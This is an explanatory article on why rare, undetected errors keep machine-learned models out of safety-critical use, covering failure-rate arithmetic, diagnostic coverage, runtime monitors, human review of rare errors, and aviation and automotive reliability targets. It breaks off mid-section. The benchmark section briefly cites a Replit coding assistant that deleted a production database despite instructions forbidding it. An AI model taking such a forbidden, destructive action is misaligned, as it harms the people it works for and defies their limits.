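# How rare, undetected errors limit the use of AI in safety-critical systems, and how reliability targets are set

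## What is the argument that rare, undetected errors can keep an AI system out of use?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Engineers have made some of these systems very dependable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

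Machine-learned models now do part of the work in safety-critical systems, or are candidates for it. Such a model learns its behaviour from training examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. It can be right almost every time, sometimes more often than the people who did the job before, but there is an argument that this is often not good enough where a mistake can kill. Software engineers had worked out most of that argument by the early 1990s, with aircraft and nuclear plants in mind.

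### The argument in steps

1. A small failure rate, multiplied by a large exposure, gives a steady count of failures. The failure rate is how often a system fails per unit of use. The exposure is the amount of use: hours, miles, decisions or units sold.
2. Some of those failures are undetected errors, meaning wrong outputs that no monitor, fallback or person catches before they take effect. An undetected error triggers no safeguard, because a safeguard needs something to set it off.
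3. Some undetected errors cause grave harm.
4. The rate of grave harm that people will tolerate is very low.
5. If nobody can show that the actual rate is below the tolerable one, nobody can justify releasing the system.

Steps 1 to 4 concern what the system does, while step 5, which is easy to miss, concerns what anyone knows about it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts most of its emphasis on step 5. It argues that a team might follow the best design practices and reach an extreme target, yet not know it had done so until the product had been in service for a very long time. A system that meets its target can therefore be kept out of use because nobody can confirm that it does. The follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), concludes that such systems either go into service with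 limited confidence in their safety or do not go into service at all.

A model that is right 99.9% of the time and makes a million decisions a day makes 1,000 errors a day. Whether the model is safe also depends on what share of those errors go undetected and what share of the undetected errors do grave harm.

harmful failures per day = decisions per day × error rate × share undetected × share of those that do harm

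Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes a thousand errors a day, checks catch 99 in 100 of them, and 1 in 100 of the rest seriously injures someone. Ten errors slip through each day, causing a serious injury every ten days, or about 36 a year. If the checks catch only half the errors, 500 slip through and five people are seriously injured every day. To limit serious injuries to one a year without improving the model, the fraction of errors that slip through multiplied by the fraction of those that cause serious injury must be less than 3 in a million. If the model sorts holiday photographs, none of its errors injures anyone, and a thousand a day are a nuisance.

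The last fraction has to be based on the undetected errors alone, because checks tend to catch glaring mistakes and leave plausible-looking ones, which may be more or less dangerous than the average error. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examines such errors in scripts that language models wrote for construction-safety calculations under US workplace rules. Of the scripts, 384 ran without any error message and would have appeared to work to a site manager, but 45.3% of those computed the wrong thing. The models were small and are now old, so the percentage doesn't show how often current ones fail this way, but the failure is the kind that step 2 describes.

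Even a very reliable system is likely to fail if it is used for enough hours. The best-known requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, which implies roughly 100 million flying hours. A system that failed once in a million hours would sound excellent to most people, but it would fail about 100 times in that fleet.

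### Harm, hazard and operating conditions

In system safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead a system to produce harm (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with the probability that the hazard becomes reality, so a reactor meltdown can be a high risk because it is so severe, and a run of minor car crashes can be one because it is so likely.

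The tolerable level of risk depends on the setting. The National Academies committee points out that the same aircraft faces different standards in commercial and military use. On this view, a system is safe enough for a particular use when its risk is below what society accepts for that use.

The use of a system includes the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are called its operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, and Khlaaf proposes it for AI systems in general, arguing that nobody can assess the risk of a model that might do anything anywhere. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. Even very capable systems can fail when conditions change. The National Academies committee describes a drone-racing system, trained by trial and error, that beat the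 Swiss champion by half a second. After a modest change to the track, human champions beat it easily.

Here, "exposure" has the broader sense given in step 1. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses it more narrowly to mean being in a situation where a particular failure would be hazardous, as described in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014).

### Failure rates come in different units

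A failure rate is always per something, and the right "something" depends on the job.

| Unit | What it suits | To get failures per hour, multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour | A system in continuous control, such as flight controls | 1 |
| Per mile | A road vehicle | Average speed in miles per hour |
| Per demand | A system that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor shutdown system | Emergencies per hour |
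| Per input | A model that answers one query or labels one image at a time | Inputs per hour |

Choosing a reliability measure takes judgement even within one industry. Flight-control failures are most likely to matter at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggested that the failure rate per flight might be a better measure than the rate per hour.

Until someone converts them, two rates in different units are not comparable, and the conversion can be brutal. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how it goes. If a program fails on any one input with constant probability p, and receives K inputs per hour for t hours, the chance of at least one failure is

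P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which for small p is very nearly 1 − e^(−Ktp).

The two NASA engineers worked backwards from a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They considered a control program that reads its sensors ten times a second, which gives it 360,000 inputs over the flight. To meet the requirement, the program can fail on no more than about 2.8 inputs in every million billion.

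In a well-known comparison, the National Academies committee sets an error rate of 5%, which it calls excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, against the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards allow for critical subsystems. The first figure is per image. The second is given without a unit, though engineers usually state such rates per hour. A camera system that labels ten images a second at 5% error produces 1,800 wrong labels an hour, which widens the gap from about eight powers of ten to twelve. Most of those errors would be harmless, though, because the system labels a new image a tenth of a second later, and a vehicle that mistakes a spaniel for a terrier still brakes. The committee is right that there is a gap, but its size is unknown until both rates are expressed as dangerous, undetected failures per hour.

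### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

Hardware wears out. A relay corrodes or a motor seizes, and when this happens is a matter of chance. The general safety standard IEC 61508 calls this a random hardware failure. According to the standard's definition, quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, a systematic failure has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur.

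Software failures are systematic, and so are those of a trained model whose parameters no longer change. If the model classifies a red light as green when a low sun stands behind the signal at a certain angle, it will do so every time. Butler and Finelli conceded that software is either correct or incorrect, and that in this sense "software reliability is meaningless", but they argued that its errors occur at random because its inputs come from an unpredictable world. In this example, nobody knows when the car will next meet that signal under that sun.

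Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn this into a definition for classifiers, the models that sort inputs into categories. They call the quantity the probability of misclassification per random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is a possible input, and I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability density of x in real use. The integral adds up the model's mistakes, weighting each by how often it will come up. A safety assessment counts only dangerous mistakes, such as calling a red light green, and leaves out those that mostly cause delay, such as calling a green light red.

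The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the conditions in which it is used. A model that errs on 1% of night images and 0.01% of day images would have an overall error rate of about 0.11% in a fleet that does a tenth of its driving at night. The same model would have an error rate of about 0.5% in a fleet that does half its driving at night.

Many current AI systems add randomness of their own. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, five times on each task. They switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice for the models where this was possible, but the outcomes still varied from run to run. They list rounding effects and server load among the likely causes.

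Khlaaf objects to this approach, arguing that techniques which assume random failure suit hardware parts, but that applying them to software is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that cause the failures. This objection limits the uses of λ but doesn't make it meaningless. An average over random inputs doesn't show where the flaw lies, and it hides clusters of failures. The definition treats successive inputs as independent, but one video frame is much like the next, and a thousand cars with the same model may all meet the same fog on the same morning. An average of one failure a day can therefore mean one failure every day or several hundred on a single day each year.

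### Why benchmark accuracy does not answer the question

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and accuracy is the share a model gets right. Accuracy counts every error equally, but the argument is about a few serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues note that a harmless formatting slip lowers an accuracy score as much as deleting files does. They cite an AI coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a model that always fails on the same recognisable tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, from one that fails unpredictably at the same overall rate. And a benchmark's mix of tasks rarely matches the mix the system will meet in use.

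The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and measured how consistent, robust and predictable they were. Those qualities improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. The researchers left harmful violations out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide catastrophic behavior that occurs only 1% of the time. Their tests provide little evidence about rare failures. One benchmark had 26 usable tasks, and five runs of each make 130 trials, far too few to detect a failure that happens once in ten thousand. The study does show that a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of a matching rise in dependability. The researchers conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

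### Where the argument can fail

A critic could challenge the limit in step 4 or the claim in step 2 that the errors go undetected, but the arithmetic in step 1 is not in dispute.

A reliability target can be too strict. Littlewood and Strigini, who did more than most to establish the argument, gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable machine would often lower the risk, partly by operating where no human surgeon could. Holding such a machine to aviation's one-in-a-billion target would lead to avoidable deaths. The same reasoning applies to driverless cars, because the alternative is a human driver. In their 2011 article, they accepted that a regulator might openly set a laxer target for a system's early years, as a political decision about acceptable risk. They preferred this to claiming more than the technical evidence could prove.

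Whether errors go undetected depends partly on the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents on the benchmark CORE-Bench, no agent's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than random guessing would. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at this on simulated customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks. A system can also have checks that don't rely on the model's stated confidence. Engineers call the share of dangerous failures that a system's own checks catch its diagnostic coverage. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the real constraint is the cost of checking. If checking an answer costs much less than producing it, as when software pulls figures out of a document, a firm can check everything and still save money, even with a model that errs often. The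 firm can't do this if checking an answer costs nearly as much as making the decision itself.

An AI system may also be used to check a person's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for judging the person and the AI together, since people tire and overlook things, and an imperfect AI reviewer can interrupt a chain of human errors. If the reviewer misses a hazard, the person is no worse off than without it, provided they still look as carefully as they would alone.

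## Why does an undetected error matter more than a detected one?

An undetected error matters more than a detected one because it triggers none of the responses that might prevent harm. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes three kinds of response to a detected error. A fail-safe system stops, as when a car brakes to a controlled halt or a medical device ends a treatment and alerts a clinician. A fail-operational system switches to a backup, which may be a second model or, more robustly, a simple conventional controller. A fail-degraded system carries on more cautiously, as when a car slows down, leaves a bigger gap and asks the driver to take over.

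Responding to a detected error takes time. Car and aviation standards require a system to finish handling a hardware fault within a fixed interval, which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PEEK*, put on the order of milliseconds. There is sometimes more time to respond to a problem with a camera system. If a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies committee would have the car slow down and move closer until it can. At ten metres, the same warning might come too late.

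Stopping is also not always safe. A chemical plant can usually shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. If its flight-control computer detects a fault and switches itself off, the crew must deal with the loss of the computer, so detection helps only if something else on board can take over. A car on a motorway can stop, but stopping in a live lane is also hazardous.

### How IEC 61508 treats undetected failures

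IEC 61508 puts a number on the difference. Its simplest case is a device that sits idle until an emergency, such as a valve that must close when the pressure gets too high. A dangerous failure leaves the device unable to do this. The standard splits the rate of dangerous failures, λ_D, into those that the system's own diagnostics detect, λ_DD, and those that they don't, λ_DU. Diagnostic coverage is the detected share:

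DC = λ_DD / λ_D

If the valve jams and the diagnostics miss it, nobody knows until the next proof test, a periodic check in which someone makes the valve work. The jam is equally likely to happen at any point between tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, use this to derive the average probability that a single device fails on demand:

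PFD_avg = λ_DU × (T/2 + repair time) + λ_DD × restoration time

Here T is the time between proof tests. Repairs usually take hours and T is usually months or years, so the formula reduces to PFD_avg ≈ λ_DU × T/2.

Suppose a device has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a proof test once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Without diagnostics, every dangerous failure is undetected, and the probability of failure on demand is the failure rate times half the test interval, 10⁻⁶ × 4,380, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³. With 90% diagnostic coverage, the undetected failure rate falls to 10⁻⁷ per hour and the probability to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The device fails just as often, but it is one-tenth as likely to be broken when it is needed. On this measure, that raises it by one safety integrity level (SIL), one of the standard's bands of required reliability.

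The detected failures are nine-tenths of all the dangerous failures, but they add only about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to the total if each takes eight hours to repair. An undetected failure disables the device for 4,380 hours on average, about 550 times as long as a detected one. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that even the eight hours count only if the plant keeps running during the repair.

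If a test can find only some kinds of failure, running it more often soon stops helping much. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, describes a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years, so its probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds just over half of the failures, reduces this to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 0.014, because the other failures would still go undetected until the full test. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) describes a pressure-protection system that appears to cut risk by a factor of 717. The factor drops to 295 once the calculation allows for proof tests that find only 85% to 98% of undetected failures, depending on the part.

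These formulas describe random hardware failures, which persist until someone finds them. A trained model's error may last for a single image, and a yearly test of the model would show nothing new, because its parameters haven't changed. But the distinction between detected and undetected failures still applies. As with the valve, once the checks are good, most of the remaining risk comes from the failures they miss.

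High diagnostic coverage is much harder to achieve for a model than for a computer chip. Wang and colleagues report that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires 90% coverage of processor faults at its second-lowest safety level and 97% at its second-highest. Chips often reach this by running the same program on two identical processor cores and comparing their outputs every clock cycle, since a stray particle of cosmic radiation is unlikely to corrupt both cores in the same way. Two copies of a trained model, however, would misread the same traffic light identically. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that copying a system does nothing about faults that all the copies share. To catch a model's mistakes, a check needs some information or method that the model lacks.

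### Confidence and abstention

Most models attach a confidence score to each output, and the simplest check is to reject any output with a low score. The system then abstains, meaning it hands the case to a person or a backup instead of answering.

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. If a wrong answer does harm C, an abstention does harm a, and the model is right with probability p, answering makes sense only when (1 − p) × C < a, or p > 1 − a/C. If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as harmful as an abstention, the model should answer only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right.

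By default, models can be far less cautious. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a language model from Google, abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. A model that answers at 40% confidence is wrong six times in ten if the confidence figure is accurate. Gemma abstained more often when its instructions set a higher threshold, so developers can adjust this cutoff.

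A higher threshold helps only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models remained overconfident. Vision models can also be confidently wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a small model to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They discarded every detection with a confidence below about 0.7, but 13% of the remaining detections still didn't match the runway closely enough to count as correct.

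The same model missed 22% of the runways, and confidence scores are even less useful for catching misses. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a detector may produce no output at all for an object it overlooks, so there is no low score to notice.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and odd behaviour

Engineers can also build a separate monitor that checks the model's inputs, internal workings or outputs. Dario and colleagues tested three such monitors on their runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images.

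| Monitor | What it checks | Errors caught, % of all images | Correct outputs rejected, % of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Whether the aircraft's position and angle fit a normal landing approach | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether the image's brightness, saturation, detail and edges fall within the range of the training images | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Model behaviour | Whether the model's internal values resemble those from its correct detections in training | 4.0 | 6.6 |
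| All three together | | 9.7 | 31.1 |

The three monitors tended to catch different errors, so together they stopped about half of the errors. But they also rejected correct outputs on nearly a third of all images, and about three in four of their rejections were mistaken. Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. A better detector would make fewer errors, but its monitors would then have to detect rarer ones.

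The researchers also deliberately damaged the images. Under heavy noise, the model failed on 82% of them, and the monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected every image, including all the failures. Under a moderate blur, like that of frosted glass, the model failed on 39%, and the monitor caught only about one in six of those failures.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not a reliable way to detect errors, because a model may handle a strange image well and fail on an ordinary one. The National Academies committee adds that a neural network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the known ones in some way that never varied in training, the network may represent it as something familiar, and the monitor won't flag it. Developers can test a monitor on new kinds of input they have thought of, but they can't check before release whether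 these resemble the ones the system will receive.

Even so, an imperfect monitor can be useful if the response to an alarm is mild. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a convoy of automated vehicles that read speed-limit signs. When a statistical test shows that the image of a sign differs too much from the training images, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. A false alarm then reduces performance somewhat but doesn't cause an emergency stop.

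### Rules and simple backups

Yang and Wang wrote a rule for a vision model's output. It required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. Software turned the rule into a small monitor, which used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the model it checked.

In 100 simulated driving scenarios made difficult by rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the vision model broke the rule 31 times without giving any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the model's output for 12 frames. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

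These are good results from a small sample. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario, which would cause far too many needless emergency stops for a car in daily use. The test also favored the monitor, because the researchers counted only violations of the rule it was built to check as failures.

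In both misses, the model confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it didn't cover these cases. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a true pedestrian must never be classified as a statue, but a monitor can apply it only if it has some other way to identify the object as a pedestrian.

Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by not identifying the object, because to avoid a collision, a car needs to know only that something solid is in its way. They looked at four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

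Their backup is a conventional algorithm that looks for obstacles in the measurements of a lidar, a sensor that gauges distance with laser light. It involves no machine learning, so engineers can work out in advance what it will detect. In a simplified version, it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the sensor. This gives the greatest distance at which the car is sure to see an obstacle of, say, 10 centimetres, and therefore the highest speed at which it can still stop in time. If that distance is 40 metres and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is about 79 kilometres per hour, less an allowance for reaction time. The learned model does the driving, and the backup intervenes if the model has missed something that the car might hit.

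The guarantee holds only under stated conditions, and it covers only whether an obstacle is there. Bansal and colleagues tested the complete system in simulation, with faults they introduced themselves. But unlike a second copy of the model, the approach analyzes the road in a different way.

A correction method based on data gives a weaker guarantee. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a simulated car in 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but in only 9 with a learned perception model. A correction step made the car safe in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the model's errors fell outside the range estimated from the data, so the guarantee didn't apply.

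### The cost of false alarms

Nearly every monitor has a threshold, and setting it to miss fewer errors causes more false alarms. When errors are rare, even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model makes a million decisions and gets 0.1% of them wrong, and its monitor catches 99% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct decisions. The monitor then catches 990 errors, misses 10, and raises 9,990 false alarms.

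| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Right decisions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 10 errors go undetected, a hundredfold improvement, but the monitor raises nearly 11,000 alarms, and only about one in eleven is real. If the model's error rate falls to 0.01%, a single error goes undetected, but the false alarms stay at about 10,000 and only one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the original error rate, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

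Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Another program can recheck ten thousand cases in little computing time, but ten thousand emergency stops on a motorway would probably cause more crashes than the errors they were meant to prevent.

False alarms are easiest to avoid when the monitor has a reference for the correct output. Bürkle, Oboril and Scholl (2024), in *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering*, built a monitor for the warning lights on a digital dashboard. It caught every corrupted symbol in their tests and raised no false alarms. The car's systems specify which of a few symbols should be showing, but no such reference exists for whatever may be on the road ahead. They also suggest averaging the monitor's score over about 60 frames so that a brief glitch doesn't trigger an alarm. The average takes about a second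 to respond, which is fine for a warning light, but a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres in that time.

### Why people miss rare errors

Many systems rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. People are poor at doing this when errors are rare. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments on visual search.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images of cluttered baggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a much larger data set from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the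 time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Training and experience don't remove the effect. In breast cancer screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare (*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*). The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners, and for drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

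Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the cause affects what might help. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many misses are hasty responses they can correct if the task allows it. Someone reviewing a queue of documents could have that chance, but a driver could not. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

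Most of the obvious ways to help people find rare targets have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common, and telling people how they had done, raised the detection of rare targets, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among the real ones was no better than having two people screen each case.

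The people in these experiments were searching images themselves, and someone who oversees a model may behave differently. But the errors an overseer looks for are about as rare as the targets in these experiments, or rarer. If a model has a 0.1% error rate, a person who checks every output will encounter an error about once in a thousand cases, a tenth as often as targets appeared in the hardest condition of the 2005 experiment.

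A monitor can help by sending reviewers only the suspicious cases. In the example above, this raises the share of cases with real errors from one in a thousand to one in eleven. But untrained searchers can still miss 40% or more of targets at a similar prevalence of 10%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. If reviewers dismissed just 10% of the real alarms, they would let through 99 errors, about ten times as many as the monitor missed.

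## How do engineers and regulators decide how rare a failure must be?

Monitors and reviewers never catch everything, so engineers and regulators have to decide how often a harmful failure may happen. Nearly every safety standard starts from the rule that the worse the effect of a failure, the lower its allowed probability. An airline can tolerate reading lights that fail every few months, but not flight controls that fail that often.

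The rule doesn't set specific numbers, and targets vary widely. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives several examples. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, could fail no more than once per 1,000 demands. The expected downtime of a US air traffic control system could be no more than three seconds a year. For some railway equipment, people have mentioned a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour, or one failure in about 114 million years.

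### Civil aviation's scale

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers the systems of large passenger aircraft. It sorts failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Each class has a quantitative safety objective, the highest average probability allowed per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | What this means in service |
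|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, or discomfort | 10⁻³ | May happen to every aircraft |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, perhaps injuries | 10⁻⁵ | May happen several times across a number of aircraft |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | May happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Should never happen in the life of the whole fleet |

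The limits are approximate because data on component failures are imprecise. The FAA may therefore accept a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. Manufacturers don't have to calculate probabilities for minor failures, because ordinary industry practice already meets the limit for them.

Regulators have applied the same scale to newer kinds of aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that the more demanding category of European rules for vertical take-off aircraft uses 10⁻³ for minor failures and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones.

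### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure for catastrophic failures goes back to British regulators in the 1960s, who were preparing to certify Concorde. The FAA's history of the figure gives their reasoning:

1. A severe accident happened about once in every million flight hours (10⁻⁶ per hour).
2. Aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of those accidents, so all system failures together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).
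3. An aircraft has no more than 100 different system failures that would be catastrophic, so each one may use up a hundredth of the total (10⁻⁹ per hour).

The first two steps rest on accident experience, though the 10% was a rough estimate. The third step is a convenience. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, repeats the calculation and describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption. The Concorde standard limited only the total, and nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets a total until someone has analysed every system on board. With a fixed share, a team can assess its own system without waiting for the others.

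In exceptional cases, EASA, the European Union's aviation agency, still lets a manufacturer rely on the total probability of catastrophic failures. If meeting 10⁻⁹ for a particular failure isn't technically or economically practicable, the manufacturer can use well-proven design methods and show that the probabilities of all catastrophic failures add up to around 10⁻⁷.

The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because the aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe, so the target is justified more by that record than by the original calculation. If regulators repeated the calculation with an accident rate of one per ten million hours, they would get 10⁻¹⁰.

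Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, derives 10⁻⁹ differently, from the rule that a catastrophic failure should never happen in the life of a fleet. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures, each is allowed a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This limit can still allow a catastrophe. If all 100 failures occurred at exactly that rate, the fleet could expect one catastrophe in its lifetime, with about a 63% chance of at least one, and a fleet ten times as large could expect ten.

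### Rules that go with the number

The FAA states that its figures are not goals for accident rates, and a calculation of 10⁻⁹ is not enough on its own. The calculation doesn't override experience showing that a failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure, however unlikely, is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

Another rule covers hidden failures. If a catastrophe requires two failures, one that the crew would notice and one that could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the chance that the hidden failure is already present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. In one of the FAA's examples, the noticeable failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a given flight. The hidden one has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³, because up to 1,000 hours can pass before anyone checks for it. The probability of both is 10⁻⁹, but the design is still unacceptable because there would be a 4 in 1,000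 chance that the aircraft was already one failure away from catastrophe.

The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly. The experiments on rare targets described above are a reason to be cautious about that assumption, although a cockpit alarm is much easier to notice than a knife in a cluttered X-ray image.

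### Safety integrity levels

Many other industries use IEC 61508 or standards based on it. Its safety integrity levels apply to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the bands for these levels.

| Level | Function used on demand: probability of failure per demand | Function in continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
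|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns match if an emergency happens about once a year. A year has nearly 10⁴ hours, so a function that is needed once a year and fails 1 time in 1,000 will fail dangerously about once in 10⁷ hours.

Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years. The protection must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands (5 × 10⁻⁴), which falls in SIL 3. As rough examples, the National Academies committee suggests SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for electronic flight controls.

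### The hardware target for cars

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Engineers choose the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be hazardous, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

For random hardware failures, the target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ at ASIL C and B. ASIL A has no target. Each figure applies to one safety goal, such as preventing the car from braking hard for no reason. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, a system just inside the ASIL D limit could violate its safety goal about four times a year across the fleet.

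The target leaves out software and trained models because their failures are systematic. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but meet a situation they can't handle, which is how a vision model usually fails. The standard sets no universal failure rate. Developers must choose and justify their own acceptance criterion, which they can base on one of several general criteria for tolerable risk.

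### General criteria for tolerable risk

Three such criteria are widely used, and they can lead to very different answers for the same system. For example, a driverless shuttle service might have 10,000 regular passengers who each ride for 200 hours a year.

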